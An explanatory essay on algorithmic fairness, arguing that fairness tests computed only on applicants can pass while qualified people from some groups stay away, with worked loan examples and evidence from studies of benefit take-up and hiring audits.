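# Unequal access and outcome fairness: how a model can pass fairness tests while exclusion grows

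## Who applies, who is chosen and how fairness is measured

Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide who receives a loan, an interview, medical treatment or a monthly payment. Researchers in the field of algorithmic fairness study whether these models treat people fairly. They often compare groups, such as women and men, usually with an outcome fairness criterion, which requires some rate of decisions or errors to be equal across groups. Auditors use these criteria to judge whether a model's disparities are tolerable, and developers use them to correct a model before release.

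The comparison usually includes only people who have a record in the system. Someone who needed a loan but never applied, or who gave up halfway through the form, appears in none of the rates. How much their absence matters depends on how many such people each group contains and what would have happened had they applied. A single loan decision is enough to introduce most of the terms needed to discuss this precisely.

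### From target population to people served

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a large bank whose online platform receives thousands of loan applications a day, the vast majority for under $1,000. The bank cannot afford to have employees assess them all, so it fits a model to its repayment records and automatically approves any applicant whose estimated probability of repayment is high enough.

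The process starts with the target population, well before the model is used. This population is everyone the system is meant to serve, whether or not they apply. For this bank, that might be every adult in its lending area who needs a small loan. Defining the population takes judgment, and a bank, a regulator and a consumer group could each define it differently. For a public benefit, the law usually settles most of the question by setting out which households are eligible.

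Applicants are the members of the target population who reach the system and get a decision. A group's participation rate is the share of its target population that applies. Some people don't apply because a relative has lent them the money they need. Others face an access barrier, which is a cost or obstacle that keeps a person from applying or from presenting the record they would otherwise have.

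The bank selects borrowers from among the applicants. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision, in this case approval. The people served are those who receive that decision and were qualified (or, for a benefit, in need). Some approved borrowers will default, so the bank selects more people than it serves.

Selection involves a score, a threshold and a label. The model computes the score from information about an applicant, such as income, debts and past repayments. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the example of the American FICO credit score, where a higher score means the person is more likely to repay. The bank approves everyone whose score is above the threshold and refuses everyone else. Lowering the threshold lets in more people who would repay, but also more who would default. The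 label is the outcome that the model learns to predict from past cases, which for a loan is whether the borrower repaid.

Labels cause more trouble than the other two parts. The bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so it has labels only for the borrowers it approved. Researchers call this problem selective labels. A label can also be a stand-in for what the decision maker cares about. In another example from Fawkes and colleagues, a company wants good employees and trains its model to predict performance review scores. Reviewers often mark some groups down unfairly. A fairness test that treats the reviews as the truth about who is qualified inherits that bias, and the model can pass the test for that reason alone.

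### Four ways to compare groups

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the modern debate to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS cited a different measure, on which Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were true. Defendants do not apply for a risk score, so the dispute hardly raised the question of who had stayed away, which does arise in lending, hiring and public benefits.

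Later that year, Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, two of the criteria researchers now use most, as alternatives to the older demographic parity. These three criteria and predictive parity can all be written in notation that uses only four letters.

| Symbol | Question about a person | Values |
|---|---|---|
| G | Which group does the person belong to? | 1 or 2 |
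| A | Did the person apply? | 1 = yes, 0 = no |
| Y | Is the person qualified, or in need? | 1 = yes, 0 = no |
| D | Did the person receive the favourable decision? | 1 = yes, 0 = no |

(Hardt and colleagues use A for the group and Ŷ for the decision.) Y has a value for everyone in the target population, including people who never apply. For them, Y is whether they would repay if the bank lent to them, which nobody observes. D is always 0 when A is 0, because the bank doesn't lend to people who haven't applied. In an expression such as Pr(D = 1 | G = 1, A = 1), the bar means "among people with", so this is the share of group 1's applicants whom the bank approves.

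Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

Pr(D = 1 | G = 1, A = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | G = 2, A = 1)

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, counting all applicants, qualified or not. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy it by approving creditworthy applicants in one group and the same percentage of carelessly chosen applicants in the other. They also object that if the groups repay at different rates, the criterion rules out even a perfect model, one that approves exactly those applicants who will repay.

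US hiring guidelines use the same selection rates but compare them as a ratio. Under these guidelines, the EEOC (2024), the federal agency for employment discrimination, generally treats a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50 percent of the men who apply and 35 percent of the women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, cautions that the threshold is only a rule of thumb. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected that it would issue a final rule rescinding the guidelines in November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the underlying statute in force, including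 employers' liability for practices with a disparate impact.

Equal opportunity narrows the comparison to qualified applicants:

Pr(D = 1 | G = 1, A = 1, Y = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | G = 2, A = 1, Y = 1)

Each side of this equation is a true positive rate. In the loan case, the criterion requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval regardless of group. It does not restrict how the bank treats applicants who would default.

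Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds a second one, for unqualified applicants:

Pr(D = 1 | G = 1, A = 1, Y = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | G = 2, A = 1, Y = 0)

These are false positive rates. Among applicants who would default, the same share in each group must get a loan anyway.

Predictive parity turns the question round. It starts from the applicants whom the bank approved and asks how many of them were qualified:

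Pr(Y = 1 | G = 1, A = 1, D = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 | G = 2, A = 1, D = 1)

An approval then carries the same information about a borrower from either group. For a yes-or-no decision, statisticians call this equal positive predictive value. For a graded score, such as the one in the COMPAS dispute, the corresponding criterion requires that people from either group with the same score be equally likely to have the outcome.

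The four can differ. In an invented example, 200 people from each group apply to the bank, but more of group 1's applicants would repay.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Would repay | 120 | 40 |
| Would default | 80 | 160 |
| Approved and would repay | 90 | 30 |
| Approved and would default | 10 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
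| False positive rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of approved who would repay | 90% | 60% |

The bank satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds here. It fails demographic parity, since it approves half of one group's applicants and a quarter of the other's, and it fails predictive parity by 30 percentage points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when groups differ in their base rates (the share who would repay, 60 percent against 20 percent in the table), only a perfectly accurate model can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. Changing the threshold would therefore not let the bank satisfy both. Someone has to choose between them, and the choice depends on what they think fairness requires in the case at hand.

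### Which people the rates cover

Every formula above contains the condition A = 1, but the mathematics doesn't require it. Hardt and colleagues define their criteria for a distribution of people without specifying who those people are. They call the criteria "oblivious" because a test uses only each person's group, true outcome and prediction, and not how the person came to be in the data. The condition A = 1 enters in practice because banks and employers have records only for applicants, and lenders know loan outcomes for only some of them.

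Fawkes and colleagues use the term "reference population" for the people over whom one would ideally compute a fairness rate. They argue that this should, at a minimum, be the population on which the decision maker uses the model. A bank that tests its model only on past borrowers does not meet that standard. They found some kind of selection problem in 85 percent of the fairness benchmark datasets they examined that were tied to a concrete decision.

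There can also be reasons to test a model on more people than those who applied. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a firm that few women apply to because they know about its years of discriminatory hiring. Comparing the people it hires with the people who apply can make the firm look blameless. A test of its hiring model could cover its own applicants or everyone applying for similar jobs. They think there is no general answer about which to use, and ask practitioners to state which population they chose and why.

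Recruiters already face smaller versions of this choice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* uses demographic parity to compare women and men across a full database of CVs, and a conditional version to compare them within particular subsets of candidates. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), on monitoring hiring systems after release, lists "pool diversity" (how well each group is represented among the candidates) separately from demographic parity and equal opportunity. But even a full database leaves out job seekers who never sent in a CV. The EEOC guidelines make some allowance for this. A difference in selection rates too small to breach the four-fifths rule may still count against an employer whose actions "discouraged applicants disproportionately", and a larger one may be excused where special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual.

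A measure that takes in the people who stayed away needs only a small change to the notation. The service rate of group g is

Pr(D = 1 | G = g, Y = 1)

which is the true positive rate without the condition A = 1. It covers every qualified or needy person in the group's target population, and it gives the share of them who receive the favourable decision. In the table above, the bank approves 90 of the 120 applicants from group 1 who would repay, a true positive rate of 75 percent. If group 1's target population contains 240 people who would repay, its service rate is 90 out of 240, or 37.5 percent.

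The exclusion gap is the difference between two groups' service rates:

Pr(D = 1 | G = 1, Y = 1) − Pr(D = 1 | G = 2, Y = 1)

With service rates of 60 percent for group 1 and 40 percent for group 2, the gap is 20 percentage points. A system can have no gap and still work badly, for example if it reaches only 5 percent of the people in need in each group. The service rate is also much harder to measure than the four criteria, because its denominator includes people the bank knows nothing about and has to be estimated from other sources.

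Several researchers have argued that access should be tested separately. *The Equity Framework* (Naggita and Aguma, 2023) proposes that decision makers check for equal access to a model before they check for equal outcomes from it.

Suppose a lender or an agency tests its model every year, and the model satisfies one of the criteria among applicants each time. Could the exclusion gap between two groups still be large, and could it grow from year to year while the model kept passing? If so, is a difference in participation enough to cause this? Does it matter that applicants differ from people who don't apply? What changes when a barrier weakens the records of those who do apply?

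## Barriers to access and whom they keep away

Suppose a man with a serious back injury would qualify for US disability benefits, but the Social Security office in his town, where staff used to help people with the forms, has closed. He might give up on claiming and never become an applicant. Or he might fill in the form by himself, forget two of his doctors, and describe his injury in less detail than he would have with help, so that the examiner judges a weaker case than the one he has.

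An access barrier can keep people from applying or weaken the records of those who do. People who stay away show up in the data only as a lower participation rate. An applicant with a weakened record looks like any other less qualified applicant, and an auditor who reads the file usually can't tell that a barrier weakened it.

### Kinds of barrier

Most kinds of barrier can have both effects, as these hypothetical examples illustrate.

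| Kind of barrier | A person stays away | A person applies with a weaker record |
|---|---|---|
| Money | She can't afford the application fee | She can't pay for the medical report that would support her claim |
| Time | He can't take a morning off work to queue | He rushes the form and leaves out a past job |
| Information | She doesn't know the benefit exists | She doesn't know which expenses to list |
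| Documents | He has lost his birth certificate | His employer pays cash, so he can't prove his income |
| Digital access | She has no way to open the online form | She uses an old phone and can't attach her payslips |
| Distance | The office is two bus rides away | He applies by phone, and nobody looks over his papers |
| Fear of rejection | She expects a refusal and doesn't try | She leaves out an illness that she thinks nobody will believe |

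The economist Catherine Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, gives an example of a weakened record. American credit bureaus have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent, so ten years of on-time rent payments add nothing to a tenant's credit record. Some companies will report rent to the bureaus, one of them for $5 a month, but lenders don't have to consider these reports. The omission affects racial groups unevenly, since White households live in 64 percent of the country's owner-occupied homes and 41 percent of its rented ones.

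A single event can raise several barriers at once. When a benefits office closes, people have to travel farther, wait in a longer queue at the next office, and do without the clerk they used to ask for help.

### Choice, rejection and missing data

Something is a barrier for a particular person if removing it, with everything else about her unchanged, would lead her to apply or to present a stronger record. A man whose relative has already lent him the money wouldn't go to the bank however easy the form was, so his absence is a free choice rather than the effect of a barrier.

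Someone who could apply but decides it isn't worth the trouble is harder to classify. A pensioner might accept an extra $16 a month if it arrived automatically but refuse to fill in a ten-page form to get it. Her choice is reasonable, but the form is still a barrier because she would have chosen differently without it. Whether the agency should remove the form is a separate question, and some economists think agencies can have good reasons to keep such forms.

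Tucker similarly distinguishes choice from circumstance. Her proposal exempts people who avoid credit cards or smartphones to leave no digital trail. A bank would struggle to tell them from people who want a smartphone but can't afford one, since both have empty files. Tucker points out that elderly and lower-income people have less access to smartphones and the internet, so a wish for privacy seems unlikely to explain most of the empty files.

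Rejection happens later than most barriers. A rejected applicant still counts in the selection rate, so a fairness test can detect a pattern in who gets turned down. Barriers and rejection overlap when a barrier weakens an applicant's record and the applicant is rejected for it. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, describe how this happened in Indiana after the state automated much of its welfare service. One missing document was enough for a denial, and many documents went missing after claimants had sent them in.

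Tucker's main concern is a different failure, which she calls algorithmic exclusion. A person reaches the system, but it holds too little data about them to return any output. She compares this to satellite navigation in a tunnel, where the map may be perfect but the device cannot locate the car. In her lending example, some applicants have no credit history, formal employment record or stable address, so the screening model produces no score for them. Tucker reports that many real systems, including some at companies connected to credit bureaus, return nothing instead of estimating the missing values as a statistician might expect.

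How algorithmic exclusion affects the fairness rates depends on what the lender does when the model returns no prediction. If the lender treats this as a refusal, the applicant counts as D = 0 and lowers her group's selection rate. If the lender sets her file aside without deciding, she drops out of the rates, just like someone who never applied. Tucker notes that a firm can detect these cases by checking which required inputs are missing. It can't detect people who never made contact this way.

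A missing output can also protect someone. Tucker limits her proposal to systems whose predictions would benefit the person. Her counterexample is the software that US immigration authorities use to find undocumented people.

### When people expect to be refused

Tucker gives the example of a credit model that requires five years of formal income. A self-employed cleaner who can't document her earnings might not apply for a small loan she would repay, because she knows about the requirement and correctly expects the bank to refuse her.

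A shorter form or a nearer branch wouldn't help a qualified borrower who lacks the required proof of income. She would apply if the bank accepted another kind of proof, so the requirement is a barrier. Whether or not we call it one, she counts in the denominator of the service rate because she is qualified but unserved. An unqualified borrower who stays away because he correctly expects a refusal doesn't affect the service rate, and he saves himself and the bank some time.

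It can be hard to tell which of these people one is looking at, because tests of need are inaccurate. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, studied an Indonesian cash program for very poor families. Officials can't observe how much a household consumes, so they estimate it from about 30 facts, such as the type of roof and whether the family owns a motorbike. Even the very poorest households rarely had more than a 40 percent chance of passing, so a very poor family that expected to fail would usually have been right.

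Many programs require recipients to prove every 6 or 12 months that they still qualify. Someone who applied successfully can later lose her benefit because she missed a renewal interview. The service rate depends on whether she receives the benefit now, so it makes sense to treat each renewal as another application, with its own barriers.

### Who drops out when applying gets harder

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, used the closing of Social Security field offices to study who gives up on disability benefits when applying gets harder. Staff at these offices help people file claims, but examiners at separate state offices make the medical decisions, so a closing makes it harder to apply without changing who decides. The agency closed 118 offices from 2000 onwards. Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more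 than two years later. The agency didn't choose the offices at random, but the timing of each closing looked close to random.

Applications fell by 10 percent after a closing, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent. The average zip code lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards per quarter, or roughly four awards for every five applications lost. In the comparison areas, a little over half of applications succeeded. So the people who gave up seem to have been more likely to qualify than those who still applied.

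As Deshpande and Li state, this reading assumes that the closings did not change how examiners classified the people who still applied. If some claimants sent in poorer applications because nobody had helped them, part of the fall in awards came from weaker records. Even with very good data, it is hard to separate a barrier's effect on who applies from its effect on the quality of applications.

Applications fell most among people with moderately severe conditions. They fell by 34 percent among people whom the agency would have refused at first and approved on appeal, and by 17 percent among people whom it would have approved straight away but whose condition might improve. They fell by about 5 percent among people who would never have qualified and 3 percent among those with the most severe, permanent conditions. The drop was also larger among people who hadn't finished high school (14 percent)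 than among college graduates (5 percent).

Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications after offices closed to congestion at neighbouring offices, where the average wait grew by about five minutes and claims took three days longer to process. They attribute only 4 percent to the longer journey and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. Applications also fell in the areas around those neighbouring offices, although their own office had stayed open. Online filing rose by 14 percent, but from such a small base that it replaced few of the lost claims. At the time, only one of the two disability programs accepted claims online. The other, which serves people with low incomes and few assets, lost twice as large a share of its adult applicants.

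Some of the people affected in the Indiana case that Wu and Meyer studied were already receiving benefits. In 2007 the state brought in IBM to process welfare applications and renewals through a website and call centres. Each family had previously dealt with its own caseworker. Under the new system, operators took the next task in a computerized queue, and claimants spoke to someone different on every call. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. Denial notices didn't explain what the claimant had got wrong, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. One woman lost her health coverage because she missed a renewal interview while she was in hospital with terminal cancer.

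Indiana halted the rollout in 2009, after 59 of its 92 counties had switched. Wu and Meyer used the remaining counties for comparison, leaving out the two most populous. A year after the switch, enrolment was 15 percent lower in food benefits (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP), 24 percent lower in cash aid for families and 4 percent lower in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2 percent lower than elsewhere.

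Wu and Meyer separated people joining a program from people leaving it. New SNAP recipients in the automated counties had earlier incomes about 9 percent lower than new recipients elsewhere, so the people who had given up at the start were mainly better off. But people who left SNAP in those counties were also about 8 percent poorer than leavers elsewhere, and more of them were disabled, so the renewal process was pushing out people in greater need. The average recipient doesn't reveal this loss, because on most measures that average moved slightly towards greater need.

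Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, found that some SNAP recipients lost their benefits at renewal because the agency had given them a late interview date. These recipients were as needy as the average participant, and a quarter of the cases stayed off the program for more than a year.

### The argument that hassle helps

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made a reasonable case that demanding applications can direct benefits to those who need them most, because people who earn more give up more pay for each hour they spend applying. Suppose a benefit worth $100 requires four hours in a queue. Someone who earns $10 an hour gives up $40 in pay and still gains $60. Someone who earns $40 an hour would give up $160, so she stays at work. The queue keeps her out without the agency checking her income. It also wastes applicants' time, but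 Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that better targeting could justify this.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, found some support for this when they made it easier to apply for SNAP. In 2012, only 42 percent of eligible elderly Americans received SNAP, compared with 83 percent of all eligible people. In 2016, the researchers identified about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid, and so probably eligible for SNAP, but didn't receive it, and divided them at random into three groups. The first group got nothing. The second got a letter saying they probably qualified, with a number to call, and most of them also got a reminder postcard. The third got the same kind of mailing, but the people who answered the phone helped callers fill in the application and collect their documents.

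Nine months later, 6 percent of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of the second and 18 percent of the third. Lack of information and help had clearly been keeping people away. But the people who joined because of the letters were less needy than those who joined unprompted. SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, and the average monthly benefit was $146 among enrollees in the first group, $115 in the second and $101 in the third. Those who joined because of the letters were also more likely to receive the minimum payment of $16 and had been in better health. This suggests that the barriers the letters lowered had mostly kept out people with less to gain.

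That conclusion applies only to people who responded. About 70 percent of those who got a letter never called, and they were poorer and sicker than those who did. Some may not have opened their mail. The experiment does not show what stopped them, or whether a visit or a phone call would have brought in needier people than the letters did.

The strongest evidence in favour of hassle comes from the Indonesian experiment. Alatas and colleagues worked with the government in 400 villages. In half of them, families had to travel to a registration site and wait to take the asset test, and so lost about half a day's work. In the other half, officials followed the usual procedure of listing likely candidates, visiting them at home and automatically enrolling those who passed.

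Beneficiaries were poorer in the villages where people had to apply, with consumption per person 21 percent lower. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to receive the money there. The small hassle of applying had improved targeting, although around 40 percent of the very poor still didn't apply.

### What decides who gives up

Whom a barrier keeps away depends partly on the kind of hassle. Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument holds only if the hassle is worse for people who are better off, which may not be true of a queue. Suppose the $100 benefit requires a trip to a distant office instead. The woman who earns $40 an hour has a motorbike and is back in half an hour, so she loses $20. The man who earns $10 an hour has to walk for four hours and loses $40. If the trip were somewhat longer or the benefit somewhat smaller, he would be put off first. Alatas and colleagues add in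 *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting* that an hour of waiting may cost a rich person more money but still harm a poor person's well-being more. Forms and paperwork also take mental effort. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li modify Nichols and Zeckhauser's model to include this effort, which people of lower ability find harder. The conclusion then reverses, and the hassle keeps out the people whom the program is meant to reach.

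How well people can predict the decision also matters. Alatas and colleagues think this explains most of their result. Better-off Indonesian families knew they would probably fail the asset test, so even a small inconvenience kept them at home. When the experimenters moved some registration sites further away, fewer people applied, but the mix of rich and poor stayed about the same, so the difference in who applied came from families' predictions and not from the added inconvenience. Predictability might also help explain the pattern after the US office closings. People whom the agency turns down at first but approves on appeal were the most likely to give up, and the outcome of their claims is especially uncertain.

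Whom a burdensome system keeps out also depends on the stage of the process. Wu and Meyer suggest that such a system drives away both the least needy and the most needy. Many first-time applicants have little to gain and drop out. By renewal, most of them have gone, and those who fail are more often people who can't cope with the process. Each program's requirements also matter a lot. When Indiana automated its system, some people were receiving SNAP, cash aid and Medicaid all at once. Over the next three years, automation reduced their enrolment in cash aid by 11.5 percent and in SNAP by 4.2 percent, but barely changed their Medicaid enrolment. Since these were the same people, differences in ability or need can't explain the gap. Cash aid required the most frequent renewals, and Medicaid was among the least demanding.

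Some of the disagreement is about what to compare a barrier with. The usual Indonesian procedure also had a barrier, because poor families missing from the officials' list could not enter the program, whereas the application process let them apply. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a system in which officials interview everyone, and found that beneficiaries under the application process would still have been poorer on average than those under the simulated system.

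People can also disagree about who is needy enough. Taking the agency's own standard of disability as correct, Deshpande and Li estimated that the office closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. When they counted only the most severely disabled people as deserving, the same data showed a net benefit, because the losses of most people whom the closings discouraged were no longer counted.

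Targeting can also improve while the service rate falls. Suppose that 100 very poor households and 100 moderately poor ones all qualify for a benefit, and 80 of each receive it. The agency then asks for more documents, and the numbers fall to 70 very poor households and 40 moderately poor ones. The very poor now make up 64 percent of recipients, up from 50 percent, so targeting has improved by the usual measure. But the service rate has dropped from 80 percent to 55 percent, and ten very poor households have lost the benefit. If the law entitles all 200 households to it, this result is hard to call a success.

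Most of these studies sort people by income, health or education, while fairness tests usually compare groups such as Black and white people. The results by race are limited and mixed. In Pennsylvania, 71 percent of enrollees in the group that got no letter were white, compared with 78 percent in each of the other two groups, so the additional enrollees were disproportionately white. In Indiana, people who left SNAP in the automated counties were 3.5 percent more likely to be non-white than those who left elsewhere. One can't assume, without measuring it, that a given barrier widens the exclusion gap between two particular groups.

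### Offices, websites and automated systems

Applying for benefits has moved online and onto the phone since most of these events. According to Wu and Meyer, ten US states offered SNAP applicants an online form, a call centre or a telephone interview in 2002, and by 2016 every state did. Local offices could matter less as a result.

Recent evidence is mixed. Bitler, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersection of Place and Need*, linked SNAP records from one state to the locations of its offices. In the two years after an office closed, participation nearby fell by 7 to 9 percent. The effect was concentrated in cities, where the next office is usually close. This would fit Deshpande and Li's finding that distance is a minor part of the problem. Hicks (2025), in *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-up and Targeting*, estimated that closures cut local welfare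 caseloads by 11.5 percent, with no clear effect on disability assistance. The closures affected every kind of recipient, but the declines were somewhat larger among younger and healthier people. This pattern is closer to the Pennsylvania result than to the result for US disability claims.

Israel is an exception. In *The unexpected impact of geographic access on take-up of social benefits*, Dahan and Tarshish found that the opening and closing of social security offices there between 1993 and 2021 had no significant effect on take-up, even for programs that people have to apply for.

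Staff cuts can create the same congestion as closing an office. In February 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would cut about 7,000 jobs at the Social Security Administration, or 12 percent of the workforce. SOC's *Doing Less With Less* (2025), a report from an advocacy group critical of the cuts, describes long waits on the phone and for appointments, and claim backlogs. It doesn't estimate how many people gave up. According to SOC, the agency has stopped publishing many of its performance figures, which makes that number harder for outsiders to estimate.

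There is much less evidence on AI-run application systems. Tucker explains how such a system can fail to return an output, but doesn't estimate how many people this affects or how many of them would have qualified. Indiana is an imperfect comparison because call centre staff handled the cases and state officials made the final eligibility decisions. An AI assistant that answers every call immediately could relieve the kind of congestion that followed the office closings. It would do less for claimants who have no phone or can't find their birth certificates, and claimants whose documents it misread might have nobody to complain to.

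## How equal treatment of applicants leaves unequal shares served

A model can pass every fairness test and still reach far fewer of the qualified people in one group than in another. A difference in participation is enough to cause this. The argument runs as follows:

1. Auditors calculate the outcome fairness criteria on applicants.
2. Equally qualified people from different groups apply at different rates.
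3. So equal rates among applicants do not produce equal service rates.

The conclusion follows from the premises by simple arithmetic, so it matters how often the premises are true.

### Tests that cover only applicants

The bias test in New York City's hiring rules covers only applicants. An employer there may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. In the rules' example, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, so their selection rate is 40 percent. That rate would be the same whether 5 or 5,000 other qualified Hispanic women had not applied.

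Employers must also publish the number of applicants in each category, so a reader who knew the local labour market could notice that few Hispanic women had applied. But the rules don't require anyone to compare applicants with the labour market. The auditor may also leave a category out of the required impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so the ratios can omit a group that rarely applies. The published summary must then explain the omission and list the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

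Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) explain in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that people come before a lending model because a lender sent them an offer or because they decided to apply, and that either route may be unfair. For example, bank staff might discriminate when they screen people before a formal application. A fairness test that covers only the people who reach the model can miss this unfairness.

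### Differences in who applies

There is good evidence that qualified people often don't apply, but less on how this differs between the groups that fairness tests usually compare. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) cites several studies in which expected discrimination deterred women from applying for jobs in male-dominated fields. Age groups can differ too. In 2012, eligible elderly Americans were only about half as likely to receive SNAP as eligible people in general, probably in large part because fewer of them applied.

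The argument depends on participation among qualified people, which can differ from participation in the group as a whole. Suppose women apply for a job half as often as men because half as many women hold the licence it requires. If every licensed person applies, the gap in participation does not leave any qualified woman unserved.

### Participation times selection

A qualified person has to apply and then be successful. The service rate is therefore the share of a group's qualified people who apply, multiplied by the share of those applicants who receive the favourable decision:

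Pr(D = 1 | G = g, Y = 1) = Pr(A = 1 | G = g, Y = 1) × Pr(D = 1 | G = g, A = 1, Y = 1)

The last term is the true positive rate. The term before it is the participation rate among qualified people, which none of the four criteria restricts. The equation holds for any model and any population, as long as only applicants can receive the favourable decision.

If a model satisfies equal opportunity, we can write t for the true positive rate that the groups share, and p₁ and p₂ for the participation rates of their qualified members. The exclusion gap is then

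t × (p₁ − p₂)

Unless the true positive rate t is zero, the gap in service rates disappears only when qualified people in both groups participate at the same rate. Making the model more accurate doesn't close the gap. A perfect model has a true positive rate of 1, so the gap in service rates equals the full gap in participation.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people who need a small loan, and 500 people in each group would repay it. In group 1, 80 percent of people apply, compared with 40 percent in group 2. Within each group, people who would repay are as likely to apply as people who would default. A bank's model approves 75 percent of the applicants who would repay and 10 percent of those who would default, in both groups.

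| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay and apply | 400 | 200 |
| Would default and apply | 400 | 200 |
| Approved and would repay | 300 | 150 |
| Approved and would default | 40 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of approved who would repay | 88% | 88% |
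| Service rate | 60% | 30% |

The model satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all at once. This is unusual, and possible here because the same share of applicants in each group would repay. Yet the bank serves 60 percent of the qualified people in group 1 and 30 percent of those in group 2, an exclusion gap of 30 percentage points.

Now suppose the bank closes its branches in the areas where most of group 2 lives and puts the money into a phone app that is more popular with group 1. Participation rises to 90 percent in group 1 and falls to 35 percent in group 2. The bank keeps the same model, which approves the same shares of applicants as before. The service rates become 67.5 percent and 26.25 percent, so the gap grows from 30 points to about 41. None of the fairness metrics changes, and the bank might think access has improved, because the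 total number of qualified people it serves rises from 450 to about 469.

The example assumes that applicants are just like the people who don't apply. In reality, the two groups often differ in quality, which can also change the rates among applicants.

### Is the denominator to blame?

One could object that this is a complaint about the denominator, and that the criteria themselves are fine. If the bank calculated the same rates over everyone in the target population, the gap would be obvious. For the first year of the example, the two calculations give these results, with group 1 first:

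| Rate | Among applicants | Across the target population |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (demographic parity) | 42.5% and 42.5% | 34% and 17% |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | 75% and 75% | 60% and 30% |
| False positive rate (part of equalized odds) | 10% and 10% | 8% and 4% |
| Share of approved who would repay (predictive parity) | 88% and 88% | 88% and 88% |

The objection is right about three of the criteria. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all fail once the calculation includes people who didn't apply. Some descriptions of the criteria already allow these people to be counted. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* describes demographic parity as matching each group's share of the positive outcomes to its share of a "baseline population". Group 2 receives a third of the bank's loans. It makes up a third of the applicants but half of the target population,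 so whether the bank passes depends on which baseline the auditor picks.

Predictive parity, by contrast, covers only people the bank approved. All of them applied, so including people who didn't apply doesn't change the result. It therefore can't detect this kind of exclusion, whichever population the auditor chooses.

So the argument is mainly a criticism of how people use the criteria. It is still a serious one, because the usual practice is hard to change when nobody knows how many qualified people did not apply.

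Counting all qualified members, not just those who apply, also reveals a problem that the model can't fix by itself. Only 200 of group 2's 500 qualified members apply. If the bank approved all of them, group 2's service rate would rise to 40 percent, still below group 1's 60 percent. To make the rates equal without attracting more applicants, the bank would also have to cut group 1's rate to 40 percent. It would then approve all of group 2's qualified applicants but only half of group 1's, which badly violates equal opportunity among applicants.

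Whenever qualified people in two groups apply at different rates, no model can equalize both their service rates and their true positive rates among applicants, unless it approves no qualified applicants. Equalizing both requires changing who applies, which may or may not be the bank's responsibility.

### The missing age group in Barcelona

An audit of a public employment agency found equal outcomes for women and men in data that contained no older people. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined Barcelona Activa, which matches registered job seekers with employers for the city council. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and choose a shortlist to send to the employer. The audit used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

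Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women were hired at about 93 percent of the rate for men, well above the four-fifths threshold. Women were also 47.6 percent of the local labour force, so they were not underrepresented among candidates. Comparing hires with the labour force instead of the candidate pool would not have revealed an overall shortfall of women.

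People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 percent of Barcelona's labour force, but the audit found none of them at any stage, from registration to hiring. A comparison of selection rates can't detect this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Candidates aged 46 to 55 were the most likely to reach a shortlist, so an auditor who looked only at the people in the data could easily have concluded that the agency favoured older workers.

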